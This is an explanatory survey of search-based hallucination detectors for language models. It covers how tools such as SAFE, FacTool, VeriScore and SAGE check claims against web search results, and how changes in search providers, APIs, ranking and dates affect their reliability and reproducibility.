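# Hallucination Detectors That Rely on Commercial Search Engines: Freshness, Reliability and Reproducibility

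## How a search-based hallucination detector works

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes write false or unsupported statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Since about 2023, researchers have built many tools to find them. One common design, the search-based detector, splits a text into short claims that a reader could check one at a time and searches the web for each. A second language model, the judge, then compares each claim with the search results and gives a verdict such as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence".

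The searches usually go through a search API, a paid interface that takes a program's query and returns a ranked list of results. Some search engines sell this access themselves, and resellers such as Serper sell Google's results. The detector's operator chooses the judge and writes its instructions, but doesn't control the engine's index (its stored copy of the web), its ranking, or its snippets (the short extracts under each result). The engine's owner can change all of these without notice, so the detector may check the same claim against different evidence a month later.

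### Why the judge needs outside evidence

A language model can also judge a claim from memory, but it tends to do this badly and to accept claims it should reject. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had ChatGPT mark the claims in machine-written biographies as true or false, first with no reference text and then with passages from Wikipedia. Human annotators found support for 42.5% of the claims written by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. ChatGPT's estimate was 82.1% from memory and 47.6% with the passages.

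Newer judge models have shown the same leniency. In *SAGE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) compared models' verdicts with those of human graders using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On a set of multi-step trivia questions, GPT-4o grading its own answers scored 0.38 without search and 0.70 with it. A model's memory can also be out of date. When asked where a yearly computational linguistics conference would take place, several models named the city of an earlier year, and a search corrected them.

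How much the evidence helps depends on the model that judges it. Chern, Chern and colleagues (2023) built *FacTool*, one of the first search-based detectors, which writes two Google queries for each claim and collects the snippets and answer boxes that Serper returns. They tested it on 233 claims they had labelled by hand. With ChatGPT as judge, FacTool classified 74.3% of the claims correctly, slightly fewer than ChatGPT did without evidence (75.5%). Since 177 of the claims were true, a program that accepted every claim would have scored 76%. With GPT-4 as judge, search raised accuracy to 84.1%, from 79.8% for the better of two versions without it.

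### From Wikipedia to the web

FActScore set the pattern that later detectors follow. It breaks a text into atomic facts, each carrying one piece of information, and reports the share of them that a chosen source supports. Min and colleagues used English Wikipedia as the source and biographies as the texts. They wanted to automate the checking because people charged about $4 to check one biography, which held between 26 and 41 facts on average. They noted that a fact counts as supported relative to a source, which the user has to trust, and that the method assumes the source's pages do not contradict one another.

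Wikipedia roughly meets that assumption for biographies, but its coverage soon falls short. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a generated biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly says Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's Wikipedia page confirms this, but FActScore checks Flaherty's page, finds nothing about it, and marks the fact as unsupported. Zhao and colleagues had three people check 786 biographical facts using the whole internet. FActScore agreed with the majority on 70.0% of the facts, and SAFE, which searches Google, on 84.5%.

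The web also offers newer facts. FacTool correctly rejected the claim that Argentina had not won the football World Cup since 1986, which had been true until December 2022. A search engine can pick up a change like that within days or hours. But using the web means giving up the assumption that Min and colleagues stated explicitly, because pages on the open web often contradict one another and the detector's operators have not chosen them.

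### SAFE, step by step

Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). The paper also introduced LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers. DailyAI reported that GPT-4 wrote the 2,280 questions, which cover 38 topics. SAFE was still in use as a baseline in August 2026, when *ElementCheck* compared its own detector with it.

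Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the Burj Khalifa, the skyscraper in Dubai, and the answer includes the sentence "It opened in January 2010 and is the tallest building in the world." SAFE handles this sentence as follows.

1. A language model splits the sentence into two facts, "It opened in January 2010" and "It is the tallest building in the world".
2. The model rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone. "It" becomes "The Burj Khalifa".
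3. The model decides whether each fact is relevant to the question. SAFE leaves irrelevant facts out of the score. Both of these stay in.
4. For each remaining fact, the model writes a Google query, receives three results, and writes the next query in the light of what has come back. It does this five times, so a fact can collect up to fifteen results.
5. The model reasons over the collected results and labels the fact as supported or not supported.

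The original set-up used GPT-3.5-turbo for the language work and Serper for the search results, according to *HalluLens* (2025), a later benchmark. Wei and colleagues defined F1@K to turn the labels into a score for a whole response. If S of the T facts in a response have support, precision is S/T. Recall is S/K, capped at 1, where K is the number of supported facts a reader would want. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 0 when S is 0.

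The early steps have drawn the most criticism. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that SAFE extracts every claim, even "3.2 is a number", and that it split one sentence about a museum into four overlapping facts, each counted in the score. SAFE's relevance test also discarded facts worth checking. When annotators compared SAFE's lists of claims with those of VeriScore, a detector that extracts only verifiable claims, they preferred SAFE's in 26 of 360 judgments. These steps don't use the search engine, but they determine which claims it is used to check.

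### How SAFE compares with human annotators

Wei and colleagues tested SAFE on the biographies from Min and colleagues' FActScore study, which already had human labels. SAFE agreed with the annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts, according to Maginative's *Google DeepMind's New Research Shows LLMs Can Outperform Humans in Fact-Checking*. The researchers then took a random sample of 100 facts on which SAFE and the annotators disagreed, and checked each one themselves with full internet access. They found that SAFE was right on 76 and the annotators on 19. SAFE cost $0.19 per response, compared with the $4 Min and colleagues had paid for human annotation. Wei and colleagues called SAFE's performance superhuman on the basis of these results.

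The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected, in VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, that "superhuman" might mean only better than an underpaid crowd worker. The annotators were freelancers paid $15 to $25 an hour, but his main point holds because no professional fact-checkers took part. A larger problem with the comparison is that the annotators were told to check facts against English Wikipedia, while SAFE could search Google. SAFE would therefore win disagreements over true facts that Wikipedia omits, however careful the annotator was. The 84.5% that Zhao and colleagues measured with annotators who could use any source fits this explanation, although their sample was far smaller. The comparison also covered only biographies, as Song and colleagues point out, so it doesn't show how accurate SAFE is on LongFact's other subjects.

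The price also depends on the set-up. SAFE cost $0.49 and took almost 29 minutes per response when Zhao and colleagues ran it one step at a time.

Wei and colleagues describe Google as arguably the most comprehensive widely accessible source for questions on any subject, but warn that it may return little on some topics and may lack depth in expert fields such as law and medicine. A SAFE label therefore records whether search results support a fact, which does not establish whether the fact is true.

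### Where the engine determines what the judge sees

It helps to write the verdict as

J(c, R(q, t))

where J is the judge, c the claim, and R(q, t) the results that the engine returns for query q at time t. The operator of the detector can hold J, c and q fixed. R belongs to the engine and t to the calendar. In SAFE the dependence runs deeper than the formula suggests, because each query after the first takes account of earlier results. If the first list changes, the second query may change with it, and the two runs then look for different things.

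A detector might check the claim "The Burj Khalifa is the tallest building in the world" by searching for "tallest building in the world". The search engine affects the verdict at four points.

A search engine can return only pages already in its index, so when a taller tower opens, the verdict on a claim about the tallest tower depends on how soon the engine stores a page about the new one. When the index holds nothing useful, which happens often, most detectors count the claim as unsupported. Song and colleagues had annotators read the search results for 320 claims, and the results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted 2.8%. Nearly all the rest were inconclusive because the results neither supported nor contradicted some part of the claim.

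The search engine then ranks a very large number of pages and returns a handful. For this query, they might be an encyclopedia entry, a travel site, and an article on the Jeddah Tower in Saudi Arabia, which its builders intend to be taller than the Burj Khalifa. If a second article on the Jeddah Tower replaced the encyclopedia entry, the judge's task would be harder.

SAFE, FacTool and VeriScore never open the page, so they depend on the snippet. If the snippet from the Jeddah article reads "the world's tallest building" and stops before "when it is finished", the judge has evidence against a true claim. Zhao and colleagues attribute part of SAFE's error to snippets that lack context. Their own detector checks a Wikipedia page first and sends one Google query only if that fails. It agreed with their annotators on 89.3% of facts, 5 percentage points more than SAFE, which sends five queries.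 Some newer systems fetch whole pages. For example, the factuality check in *DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants, pairs Serper with a tool that downloads the page's text.

Finally, the operator sets a maximum number of results per query, though the engine may return fewer. SAFE asks for three per query, while VeriScore sends the claim itself as its only query and takes up to ten. In the annotations by Song and colleagues, the top result supported or contradicted the claim 35.6% of the time, results six to nine did so between 27% and 29% of the time, and the tenth did so 13.3% of the time. Stopping at three results therefore misses a good deal of relevant evidence. But more searching also has a drawback, since Zhao and colleagues saw many duplicates among SAFE's results and suspect that the surplus distracts the judge.

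*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) includes a direct test of how much the retrieved evidence matters, in which the judge stayed the same and only the evidence varied. On 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims checked by professional fact-checkers, accuracy was 38.1% with passages from a simple keyword retriever and 87.3% with evidence selected by human annotators. The gap was narrower on 55 claims about climate, where accuracy was 60.0% with the retriever's passages and 70.9% with the annotators' evidence. These samples are small, and a keyword retriever is a poor substitute for Google.

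In studies of live detectors, poor evidence accounts for a smaller share of the errors. Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *FIRE*, examined 135 mistakes made by their detector and traced 30 to missing or wrong search evidence and 26 to faulty or over-strict reasoning. Most of the others came from bad test items, debatable claims and errors in the judge's memory. The judge seems to cause about as many errors as the search results when the engine is good and the claims are ordinary, but the results limit the detector's accuracy when the claims are hard or the retriever is weak.

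### SAGE and short answers

SAGE, presented at the ACL conference in July 2026 by a different group from SAFE's, extends the same idea to short answers. It doesn't split them, because a short answer is usually a single claim. It runs three rounds for each answer. In each round, it writes a query, takes up to three snippets from Serper, condenses them, and notes whether they support the answer and what is still missing. It uses these notes to write the next query. After the last round, the judge receives the whole record and labels the answer true or false.

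On a set of ambiguous questions, agreement with human graders rose from a kappa of 0.65 with one plain search to 0.91 with all three rounds. A fourth round made results worse, which Badshah and colleagues attribute to redundant and irrelevant material. They also acknowledge that SAGE cannot discount sources that agree on something false.

### Two uses of a detector

People put these systems to two different uses, and a change in the search results does different damage in each.

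One way to test a detector is to run it on a fixed list of claims that are already labelled true or false. Xie and colleagues did this when they compared FacTool, SAFE and their own FIRE on 559 claims from three collections. With GPT-4o as judge, SAFE and FIRE both scored an F1 of 0.90 on the true claims in FacTool's list. On the false claims, SAFE scored 0.71 and FIRE 0.68. Checking verdicts against labels reveals the detector's errors, unless the labels are wrong. Xie and colleagues found that 11 of the 135 mistakes they examined were probably correct verdicts on mislabelled claims.

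The other use is to score a model's new output. LongFact and the factuality score in DailyReport both serve this purpose. Nobody knows the right answers in advance. The detector extracts whatever claims the text contains and reports the share it could support. If the search engine fails to return a page that supports a claim, the model's score falls, and the score doesn't show that the search was the cause.

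Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* how much a detector's scores can depend on its evidence source. They used VeriScore to score models trained with five methods meant to make them more truthful, then rechecked the biography claims against each subject's Wikipedia article. Precision fell by about 20 points for every method whose models wrote long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed. By comparison, the largest gap in precision between a trained model and the untrained one had been 7 points. Even when the evidence source stayed the same, two scoring runs extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of the responses.

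Two people also labeled 300 of the claims that VeriScore had checked. Where both agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Its mistakes were mostly rejections of claims that both people had accepted, so its precision figures are more likely to be too low than too high.

An earlier paper, *FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024), replaced Google with a Wikipedia retriever inside SAFE to save money and reported very little effect: the number of supported facts correlated at 0.93 with the original and the number of unsupported facts at 0.82. The apparent conflict with Amatya and colleagues' finding can be resolved, because a correlation stays high when every score drops by a similar amount, and long responses have more facts of both kinds with either source. Amatya and colleagues also allowed only the subject's own article, the same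 restriction that led to FActScore's error about Lanny Flaherty. A Wikipedia retriever may therefore be adequate for ranking responses that differ widely, but it is a poor basis for comparing precision figures from two different sources or for separating models that lie a few points apart.

A detector that uses live search can get different results on different dates. If it checks the same list of claims on both dates, a shift in the search results appears as a change in its accuracy. If it scores a model in January and its successor in June, the shift also affects the difference between their scores, and the scores alone can't distinguish it from a real improvement or decline in the model.

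### Measuring how far two result lists agree

The simplest way to measure how similar R is on two dates is the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of results the two lists share divided by the number of distinct results across both. Suppose a detector keeps the top three pages. If Monday's and Friday's lists share two pages, they contain four distinct pages in total, so the overlap is 2/4 = 0.5. If they share one page, it is 1/5 = 0.2. The measure is very sensitive when lists are short, since replacing just one of three pages lowers it from 1 to 0.5.

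Jaccard overlap ignores order. Rank-biased overlap, or RBO, takes it into account and gives more weight to the top places. At each depth d, let A(d) be the number of pages that the two top-d lists share, divided by d. RBO is a weighted average of these values:

RBO = (1 − p) × [A(1) + p·A(2) + p²·A(3) + …]

The parameter p lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller p puts more weight on the top ranks. Because the sum extends past the end of any real list, a common version assumes that agreement stays constant beyond the last depth observed.

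Suppose Monday's list is a, b, c, and Friday's is either a, b, d or b, a, d. Jaccard overlap with Monday's list is 0.5 in both cases. With p = 0.9, RBO is 0.73 for a, b, d and 0.63 for b, a, d, where the top two results are swapped. With p = 0.5, the values are 0.92 and 0.42. An RBO value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing p.

Both measures compare the addresses of search results, but the judge reads their text. If two different pages carry the same sentence about the Burj Khalifa, the verdict stays the same despite a low overlap. The text can also change while the overlap stays at 1, because the search engine can return the same page with a new snippet.

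## Choosing a search provider

Two search engines can return very different pages for the same query. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared the unpaid results from Google and Bing for 100 queries. The mean rank-biased overlap (RBO, p = 0.9) was 0.14, the value two lists would get if they shared one page in seven at every depth. Two simultaneous runs of the same queries on Google had a mean RBO of 0.86, so random variation accounts for little of the gap between the engines.

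The 100 queries came from a collection that includes shopping and "near me" searches as well as factual questions, and a low overlap in search results doesn't always change the verdict. But switching from Google to Bing gives the judge model mostly new evidence, so a paper that names its judge model but describes its search only as "web search" leaves out a large part of its method.

### What is on offer in late 2026

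Providers differ in who owns the index, what the user can set, and who can cut off the supply.

Brave, which makes the Brave browser, runs its own search index and sells access to it. When Selvam and Ghosh (2026) compared three search APIs in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, they could fix Brave's number of results, country, language and safe-search filter, and they received extra snippets from the pages it found. Users can't stop the index from changing, but they buy access directly from its owner, so no upstream supplier can withdraw.

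Serper and SerpApi scrape Google's public results pages and sell the results. SerpApi also covers Bing and can imitate a phone or a desktop computer in a chosen city. In tests by Grossman and colleagues, the RBO between two Google searches fell from 0.86 to 0.84 when the city differed and to 0.79 when the device differed. The RBO between SerpApi's results and those in an ordinary signed-in browser was 0.79, about the same as between two SerpApi collections (0.81), so SerpApi was a faithful source at the time.

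A reseller's customer cannot control how Google changes its search ranking or whether the reseller keeps its access to Google's results. Between March and August 2026, Google logged two broad "core" updates and three spam updates, and each core update took about twelve days to roll out.

Tavily, Firecrawl and Exa sell search services for programs built on language models. Tavily and Firecrawl can return the text of each page along with the results, so the operator doesn't have to download it separately. Tavily also has settings for search depth and topic, and Firecrawl has one for region. It can be hard to tell whose index a provider uses. According to the investment research firm Sacra, in *Bing API Deprecation Impacts Tavily*, Tavily doesn't own the index it relies on and has to find a replacement when a large supplier withdraws. Such a change could alter a detector's results even if the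 operator kept using the same product with the same settings.

Finally, some companies build search into their language model APIs. The operator sends a claim, and the model decides whether to search, writes the queries, reads the results and answers. This option requires the least work from the operator but gives them the least control. When Grossman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with the search built into Google's Gemini API, the model answered 121 of their queries without any sources, sometimes because it relied on memory. A detector that relied on memory in this way would again judge claims leniently.

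Although Google calls this feature "Grounding with Google Search", its sources differed greatly from those on Google's results page, with a mean RBO of 0.21. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers that Google's ordinary search returned regularly, including the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*. All of them block Google-Extended, Google's control for keeping website content out of Gemini's training and answers. A detector that uses this feature would check news and science without some of the most useful sources. Its evidence would also be less stable, because the sources from two identical Gemini requests had an RBO of 0.52.

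### The end of the Bing Search APIs

Until 2025, developers could buy Bing's search results directly from Microsoft. On 12 May 2025, Microsoft stopped new sign-ups for the Bing Search APIs and announced that it would shut them down on 11 August (PPC Land, 2025). Its documentation confirms that the APIs shut down on that date. Thurrott's *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs* (2025) cited reports that larger customers, such as the search engine DuckDuckGo, would keep their access, but this exception did not help research groups.

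Microsoft told customers to move to Grounding with Bing Search, a feature of its Azure cloud service. The old API returned a ranked list, R(q, t), which the operator's own judge read. With the new service, a model on Azure decides whether to search, reads what Bing returns and writes an answer. According to PPC Land, developers receive the answer with its citations and a link to the Bing query, but not the text that the model read. They can set the number of results, the market, the language and how recent the pages must be.

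An operator could still ask the Azure model whether a claim is true and use its answer as the verdict, but that would be a new detector, because the operator could no longer hold the query fixed or give the same search results to a different judge. Microsoft's *Grounding with Bing* also states that other programs can't use the outputs directly.

Microsoft has changed the price of Bing search results more than once. According to PPC Land, the old APIs cost $6, $15 or $25 per 1,000 searches, depending on the tier. Microsoft's *Pricing for Bing Search APIs, with your LLM* listed a separate rate of $28 for use with language models. The replacement cost $35 in 2025, which PPC Land calculated as an increase of 40% to 483%. By June 2026, Microsoft was charging $14, less than every old rate except the $6 one, although users also pay for the model that reads the results.

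Even $14 per thousand searches is a lot for a detector that searches as often as SAFE. At five queries per fact, a biography with 30 facts needs up to 150 queries, which would cost $2.10 if each query were billed as one search. Wei and colleagues reported a total cost of $0.19 per response for SAFE, so they must have paid Serper far less per query.

Published detectors whose code calls the old Bing API no longer work as released, because the API has shut down. Another group can connect the code to a different engine, but the RBO of 0.14 between Bing and Google suggests that the judge would receive mostly different pages. The accuracy measured with Bing doesn't carry over to the new version, which needs a fresh test on labelled claims. If the authors saved the search results and had the right to share them, others can at least repeat the judging step.

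### Google's official API and its limits

Google is closing its own equivalent, the Custom Search JSON API. Brave's *Alternatives to the Google Search API* (2026), a guide from a competitor, dates the API to about 2010 and describes it as a staple for independent developers, researchers and small companies. Google's official documentation, *Custom Search JSON API*, states that the service is closed to new customers and will end on 1 January 2027. Until then, existing customers get 100 free queries a day and pay $5 per 1,000 beyond that, up to 10,000 a day. At 150 queries per biography, the daily limit is enough for about 66 biographies.

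Google announced the closure in January 2026 in *Evolving Programmable Search Engine* and named two alternatives. The first, Vertex AI Search, covers up to 50 web domains. It might suit a detector that checks medical claims against a chosen list of health agencies, but not one that must check claims on any subject. The second offers the full index, which customers must ask about through a form. heise online's *Google is discontinuing its free web search index for developers* reported that Google publishes no prices for it and quotes each customer individually. Anyone who starts a detector in December 2026 and wants Google's ranked results therefore needs either an individual agreement with Google or a reseller.

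Google has also made its results pages harder to collect in bulk. Programs used to be able to get 100 results on one page by adding a parameter to the search address. This stopped working around 11 September 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2025), and many tools that track positions in Google's results broke. Google later confirmed that it doesn't support the parameter, according to *Google's Update to Rank Tracking* (Goloy, 2025).

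This limit barely affects SAFE and VeriScore, since neither reads more than ten results per query. But designs that gather many pages and use a second program to pick the best passages now need about ten requests to collect what one used to return. Each extra request costs money and gives Google another chance to block the scraper.

### Buying Google's results from a reseller

Resellers faced difficulties in the second half of 2026. *google.com/goto Is Live* (2026), a post on a search-marketing vendor's blog, reports that Google confirmed on 26 August that it had begun replacing the addresses in its results with coded links that lead to the page only through Google. People who click the links notice little, but programs can no longer read the pages' addresses from the list. The post estimates that rank trackers, the companies that record where their clients' websites appear in Google, need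 500 to 1,000 requests to recover the addresses for one search term.

A detector needs the original address of each result if it opens pages or excludes certain websites, but it can work without the address if it reads only snippets. Jaccard overlap and RBO are also useless on coded links unless the reseller restores the original addresses, because the same page could appear under two different codes.

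A worse problem began around 11 September, when Google started returning wrong results to some scrapers instead of blocking them. The rank tracker DemandSphere found wrong results on 11% of its daily checks (Rijo, 2026, *Google returns wrong results on 11% of DemandSphere's daily rank checks*). Its competitor Nozzle found altered results on 8% of pages, and tracked websites had vanished from the top ten on 58.6% of those altered pages (Rijo, 2026, *Google feeds rank trackers swapped results on 8% of pages, Nozzle finds*). Nozzle's figures imply that tracked sites were missing from the top ten on about one results page in twenty.

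These figures come from companies that count their own requests, and they don't measure how often customers of Serper or SerpApi receive altered results, but resellers have to get past the same defences. In October, *Third-Party Google Rank Tracking Not Fully Working Now* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that Google was blocking scrapers more successfully than it had in a long time. Grossman and colleagues found a close match between SerpApi and an ordinary browser before these changes, so it may no longer hold.

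Wrong results do more damage to a detector than an outage because they can go unnoticed. A failed request produces an error message, and the operator can repeat the request, but a list of results can look normal even when it lacks the page that supports a true claim. SAFE sends five queries and so has several chances to find that page, while VeriScore sends only one. *How Rank Trackers Say They Handle Suspect Google Results* (Southern, 2026) describes how some rank trackers now screen suspect results and what they tell customers about past data. A detector's operator could screen results in a similar way by adding to every run a few searches for which the right page is already known.

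Google also sued SerpApi under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that forbids people to get around technical barriers protecting copyrighted works. The barrier in this case is SearchGuard, which Google uses to keep automated programs away from its search results. On 20 July 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed all of Google's claims (PPC Land, 2026). Google cannot refile its claims over results that contain no copyrighted material, according to Search Engine World's *In a Win for SEO's and Webmasters, Googles' SERPAPI "Scraping" Lawsuit Tossed*. It could try again over licensed content, such as some of the images in its information panels, if it could show that the copyright owners had authorised the use of SearchGuard to protect that content.

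Google filed a new complaint in August, which added terms from its licensing agreements (Southern, 2026, *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms*) and dropped its arguments about Shopping and Maps results (Rijo, 2026, *SerpApi asks judge to end Google's scraping case over three unseen contracts*). The judge dismissed this version in November and said she would close the case permanently unless Google amended it once more by 30 November. She ruled only that Google had not alleged enough facts to support its claims under this law. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, stresses that the judge did not declare scraping lawful.

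A different court has been less favourable to SerpApi. The discussion site Reddit sued both SerpApi and Perplexity, whose AI search engine allegedly used SerpApi to collect Reddit posts from Google's results. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary of *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the court let most of the DMCA claims proceed. It rejected the argument that SearchGuard can't count as a barrier when any human visitor can read the same page, and compared the system to a lock that uses face recognition to admit only residents. The judges reached different conclusions partly because Reddit's complaint described its licence terms in detail and Google's first complaint did not.

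The ruling matters to resellers' customers because the legal risk may extend to them. The court also kept Perplexity in the case, finding it plausible that Perplexity had itself got around the barrier, since it set the parameters and ran the queries. The operator of a detector that uses SerpApi does much the same. At this stage a court decides only whether the alleged facts, if true, would break the law, so neither company has lost. A research group is also a far less likely target than a commercial search engine.

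A detector that has to run for years is generally better off with an engine that sells its own index, even if Google's results suit the claims more closely. A reseller of Google's results still makes sense for repeating work with SAFE, FacTool or VeriScore, because the published scores of all three depend on those results.

### Three providers, one score

Selvam and Ghosh's experiment shows what an operator can miss by comparing a detector's scores across a few providers, a test that might reasonably lead them to take the cheapest if the scores are about the same.

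One experiment compared three search providers, Brave, Tavily and Firecrawl, by switching between them in an otherwise unchanged agent. An agent is a program in which a language model decides when to search and which pages to open. The model, GPT-5.4, could take up to ten turns per question, and each search returned at most ten results with titles, addresses and snippets. The same external tool fetched the text of any page the agent opened, whichever provider had found it. The 100 questions came from SealQA, a collection built around questions for which search results conflict or don't help.

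A second model, Kimi-K2.6, then marked whether each result the agent had seen was enough to give the correct answer. One of the two researchers checked 180 of these labels without knowing the provider and agreed with 164 of the 174 that were clear enough to judge.

| | Brave | Tavily | Firecrawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 100 | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| Questions with supporting evidence before the agent opened any supporting page | 30 | 16 | 16 |
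| Further questions with support only on an opened page | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Questions on which the agent tried to open a page | 65 | 76 | 81 |
| Share of supporting search results in first place | 13% | 50% | 13% |
| Contradicting results for each supporting one | 0.92 | 1.87 | 2.59 |
| Median length of the search results per question, in tokens | 7,810 | 5,911 | 2,704 |

The totals in the first row are almost identical, but they come from partly different sets of questions. The agent solved only 10 questions with all three providers, 12 with exactly two, 22 with exactly one, and 56 with none. At least one provider led to a correct answer on 44 questions, compared with 26 for the best provider alone. The outcome differed between runs with different providers on 34 questions, but the gains and losses nearly cancel out in the totals.

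Two versions of a detector could therefore reach the same accuracy on a test list while disagreeing about many of the claims. Someone who wants only an average can mostly ignore these disagreements, but they matter a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether a particular sentence is true, or who uses the detector on a new subject where the gains and losses may no longer cancel out.

The totals also depend on things other than search. With Firecrawl, the agent answered 26 questions correctly but saw sufficient evidence on only 19, so for at least seven correct answers, Kimi-K2.6 had labeled no single result sufficient. The agent may have remembered those answers or combined information from several pages, or the labels may be wrong. With Brave, it saw sufficient evidence on 33 questions but got at least eight of them wrong. One question was how many seasons of a television contest the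 singer Blake Shelton had won between 2015 and 2023. A snippet listed the five seasons, but others nearby mentioned his nine wins overall, and the agent answered nine.

SAFE, FacTool and VeriScore read only snippets, so they can't make up for thin search results by opening pages, as some agents can. For them, the second row of the table is more informative than the first, and Brave leads there by 30 to 16. The gap is too large for the choice of questions to explain. Selvam and Ghosh give a 95% interval of 4 to 24 questions for Brave's lead over Tavily and 6 to 22 for its lead over Firecrawl.

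The best provider may also depend on how many results the detector reads. VeriScore makes a single query, so the closest comparison is the agent's first search on each question. That search found supporting evidence on 24 questions with Brave, 12 with Tavily and 9 with Firecrawl. If the detector read only the top result, Tavily would come first with 9 questions, ahead of Brave with 5 and Firecrawl with 2. These top-result counts are small enough that a different set of questions could reverse the order of Brave and Tavily.

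Brave's advantage may come as much from longer snippets as from better search. Its median result contained nearly three times as much text as Firecrawl's. Per 1,000 tokens, the two returned a similar number of supporting results (0.113 and 0.099), and Firecrawl covered more questions (0.053 against 0.033). Longer snippets help a detector either way, but the operator pays for the extra tokens the judge model processes. Selvam and Ghosh didn't compare the engines on equal amounts of text, so their data can't show which one finds better pages.

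A more serious gap is that the test included only one run per provider. Even with a single provider, an agent would probably solve different questions on each attempt, because both the model and the engine vary. Three runs with Brave alone might together have solved 30 different questions, or 40. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the rise from 26 to 44 comes from using different providers. The web could also have changed between runs, but probably not by much, because they all took place within two hours on the morning of 17 May 2026.

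The figure of 44 is based on the assumption that someone picks out the correct answer afterwards. A real system that queried several engines and merged their results, which is known as metasearch, would have to choose among conflicting answers without knowing which was right.

The totals also don't prove that the providers are equally good. The 95% interval for the difference between Brave and Tavily runs from nine questions in Brave's favour to nine in Tavily's. The experiment used only one model and one set of instructions, and Selvam and Ghosh warn that another model or search strategy could change how the providers compare. Its questions were also unusually hard, whereas most claims in a biography are much easier to check.

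Their method is easier to reuse than their ranking. An operator can send a small sample of labelled claims to each candidate provider and count how often the results support or contradict each claim, before looking at any verdicts. The operator can then use a second sample to check whether the provider with the better evidence also leads to better verdicts from the operator's own judge.

### Using one engine for every system

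Evaluations that compare models usually give them all the same search engine. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) does this in FACTS Search, a benchmark from Google that tests how well language models answer questions with the help of a search tool. Every model receives the same description of the tool and searches through Brave's API rather than Google's own engine. The researchers argue that performance depends heavily on the search tool, so scores are comparable only if all models use the same one.

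In their results, Gemini 3 Pro answered 83.8% of the 1,884 questions correctly and GPT-5 77.7%. If Gemini had searched Google and GPT-5 had searched Bing, the six-point difference could have come from the engines. The same applies to detectors. Precision fell sharply when Amatya and colleagues switched from search results to Wikipedia, so it isn't fair to compare a new detector with a baseline that uses a different engine.

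Testing every model with the same search engine doesn't guarantee that the models would rank in the same order with a different one. Each model writes its own queries, and a developer may have trained a model with a particular engine, in which case the model would work better with that engine. A high score on FACTS Search shows that a model works well with Brave. Checking whether the ranking holds more generally would require repeating at least part of the test with a second engine.

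Gaps in a search engine's index also affect scores. The people who checked the FACTS questions confirmed the answers with Google, but the models search with Brave. If Brave hasn't indexed the page with the answer, every model is at a disadvantage, which lowers all the scores but keeps the comparison between models fair. The problem is worse for a detector that reports what share of a model's claims are true, because readers take that percentage at face value and don't just use it to rank models.

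Even if every model uses the same search engine, that engine can change between tests. The FACTS leaderboard accepts new models, and each one searches Brave's index as it stands on the day of its test. Cheng and colleagues reduced the problem by keeping only questions whose answers three raters considered unlikely to change within five years. This helps keep the answer key accurate, but the page that contains an answer can still disappear or drop out of the top results, and a new page can make a hard question easy.

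Finally, a benchmark that relies on one search engine depends on one company continuing to sell access to it. If Brave withdrew its API, as Microsoft did, Google's team would have to retest every model on the leaderboard with another engine, which would be impossible for models that their developers had already taken offline.

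## Fixing the date of the evidence

A search engine can return a page that is accurate for a different time from the claim being checked. The evidence may be older than the fact. After a country opens a nuclear reactor, pages with the old count stay online, and the engine may take days to index a page with the new one, so a detector may reject a true claim or accept one that has just become false. The evidence may also be newer than the claim. If a chatbot gives the right count in January and an operator checks the answer in June, after another reactor has opened, the June pages contradict a statement that was true when the chatbot made it. When a detector is tested on old claims, newer pages may also contain the answer it is supposed to work out for itself.

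### One claim, two correct verdicts

*PASS-FC* (Zhuang, 2025) follows the claim "The United States has 94 operating reactors" through a search-based detector of the same name. The detector's Google searches returned figures from the data company Statista and the US government's Energy Information Administration.

| Date of the figure | Reactors | Source | Verdict on "94" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 94 | Statista | supported |
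| 2021 | 93 | Statista | refuted |
| 2022 | 92 | Statista | refuted |
| 1 August 2023 | 93 | EIA | refuted |
| 30 April 2024 | 94 | EIA | supported |

PASS-FC dated the claim to 26 July 2023, and its judge rejected the claim because the sources for that year gave 93. A detector that ignored dates and searched in 2024 would probably have found the newer figure and accepted the claim. Each verdict is correct for its date, but a test set has only one label per claim.

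The judge's reasoning was weaker than its verdict. It suggested that the sources with 94 might refer to a future projection, although the EIA snippet was dated April 2024. The results also don't establish the exact count on 26 July, since it rose from 92 to 93 between Statista's 2022 entry and 1 August 2023. This doesn't affect the check of a claim of 94, but a claim of 93 would have needed a more precise source.

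### Attaching a date to a claim

PASS-FC gives every claim a "claim period", the time during which the statement must hold for the claim to be true. Zhuang calls this step temporal grounding. It starts from the validation date, the date on which the test set's labels are valid. For example, the validation date might be 21 December 2024 for a claim about a Madagascar zone at a Universal Studios theme park.

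- "Universal Studios features a Madagascar zone in 2010" names its own time, so the claim period is 2010.
- "Universal Studios features a Madagascar zone three years ago" is relative, so PASS-FC counts back from the validation date to 21 December 2021.
- "Universal Studios features a Madagascar zone" gives no time, so the claim period is the validation date itself.

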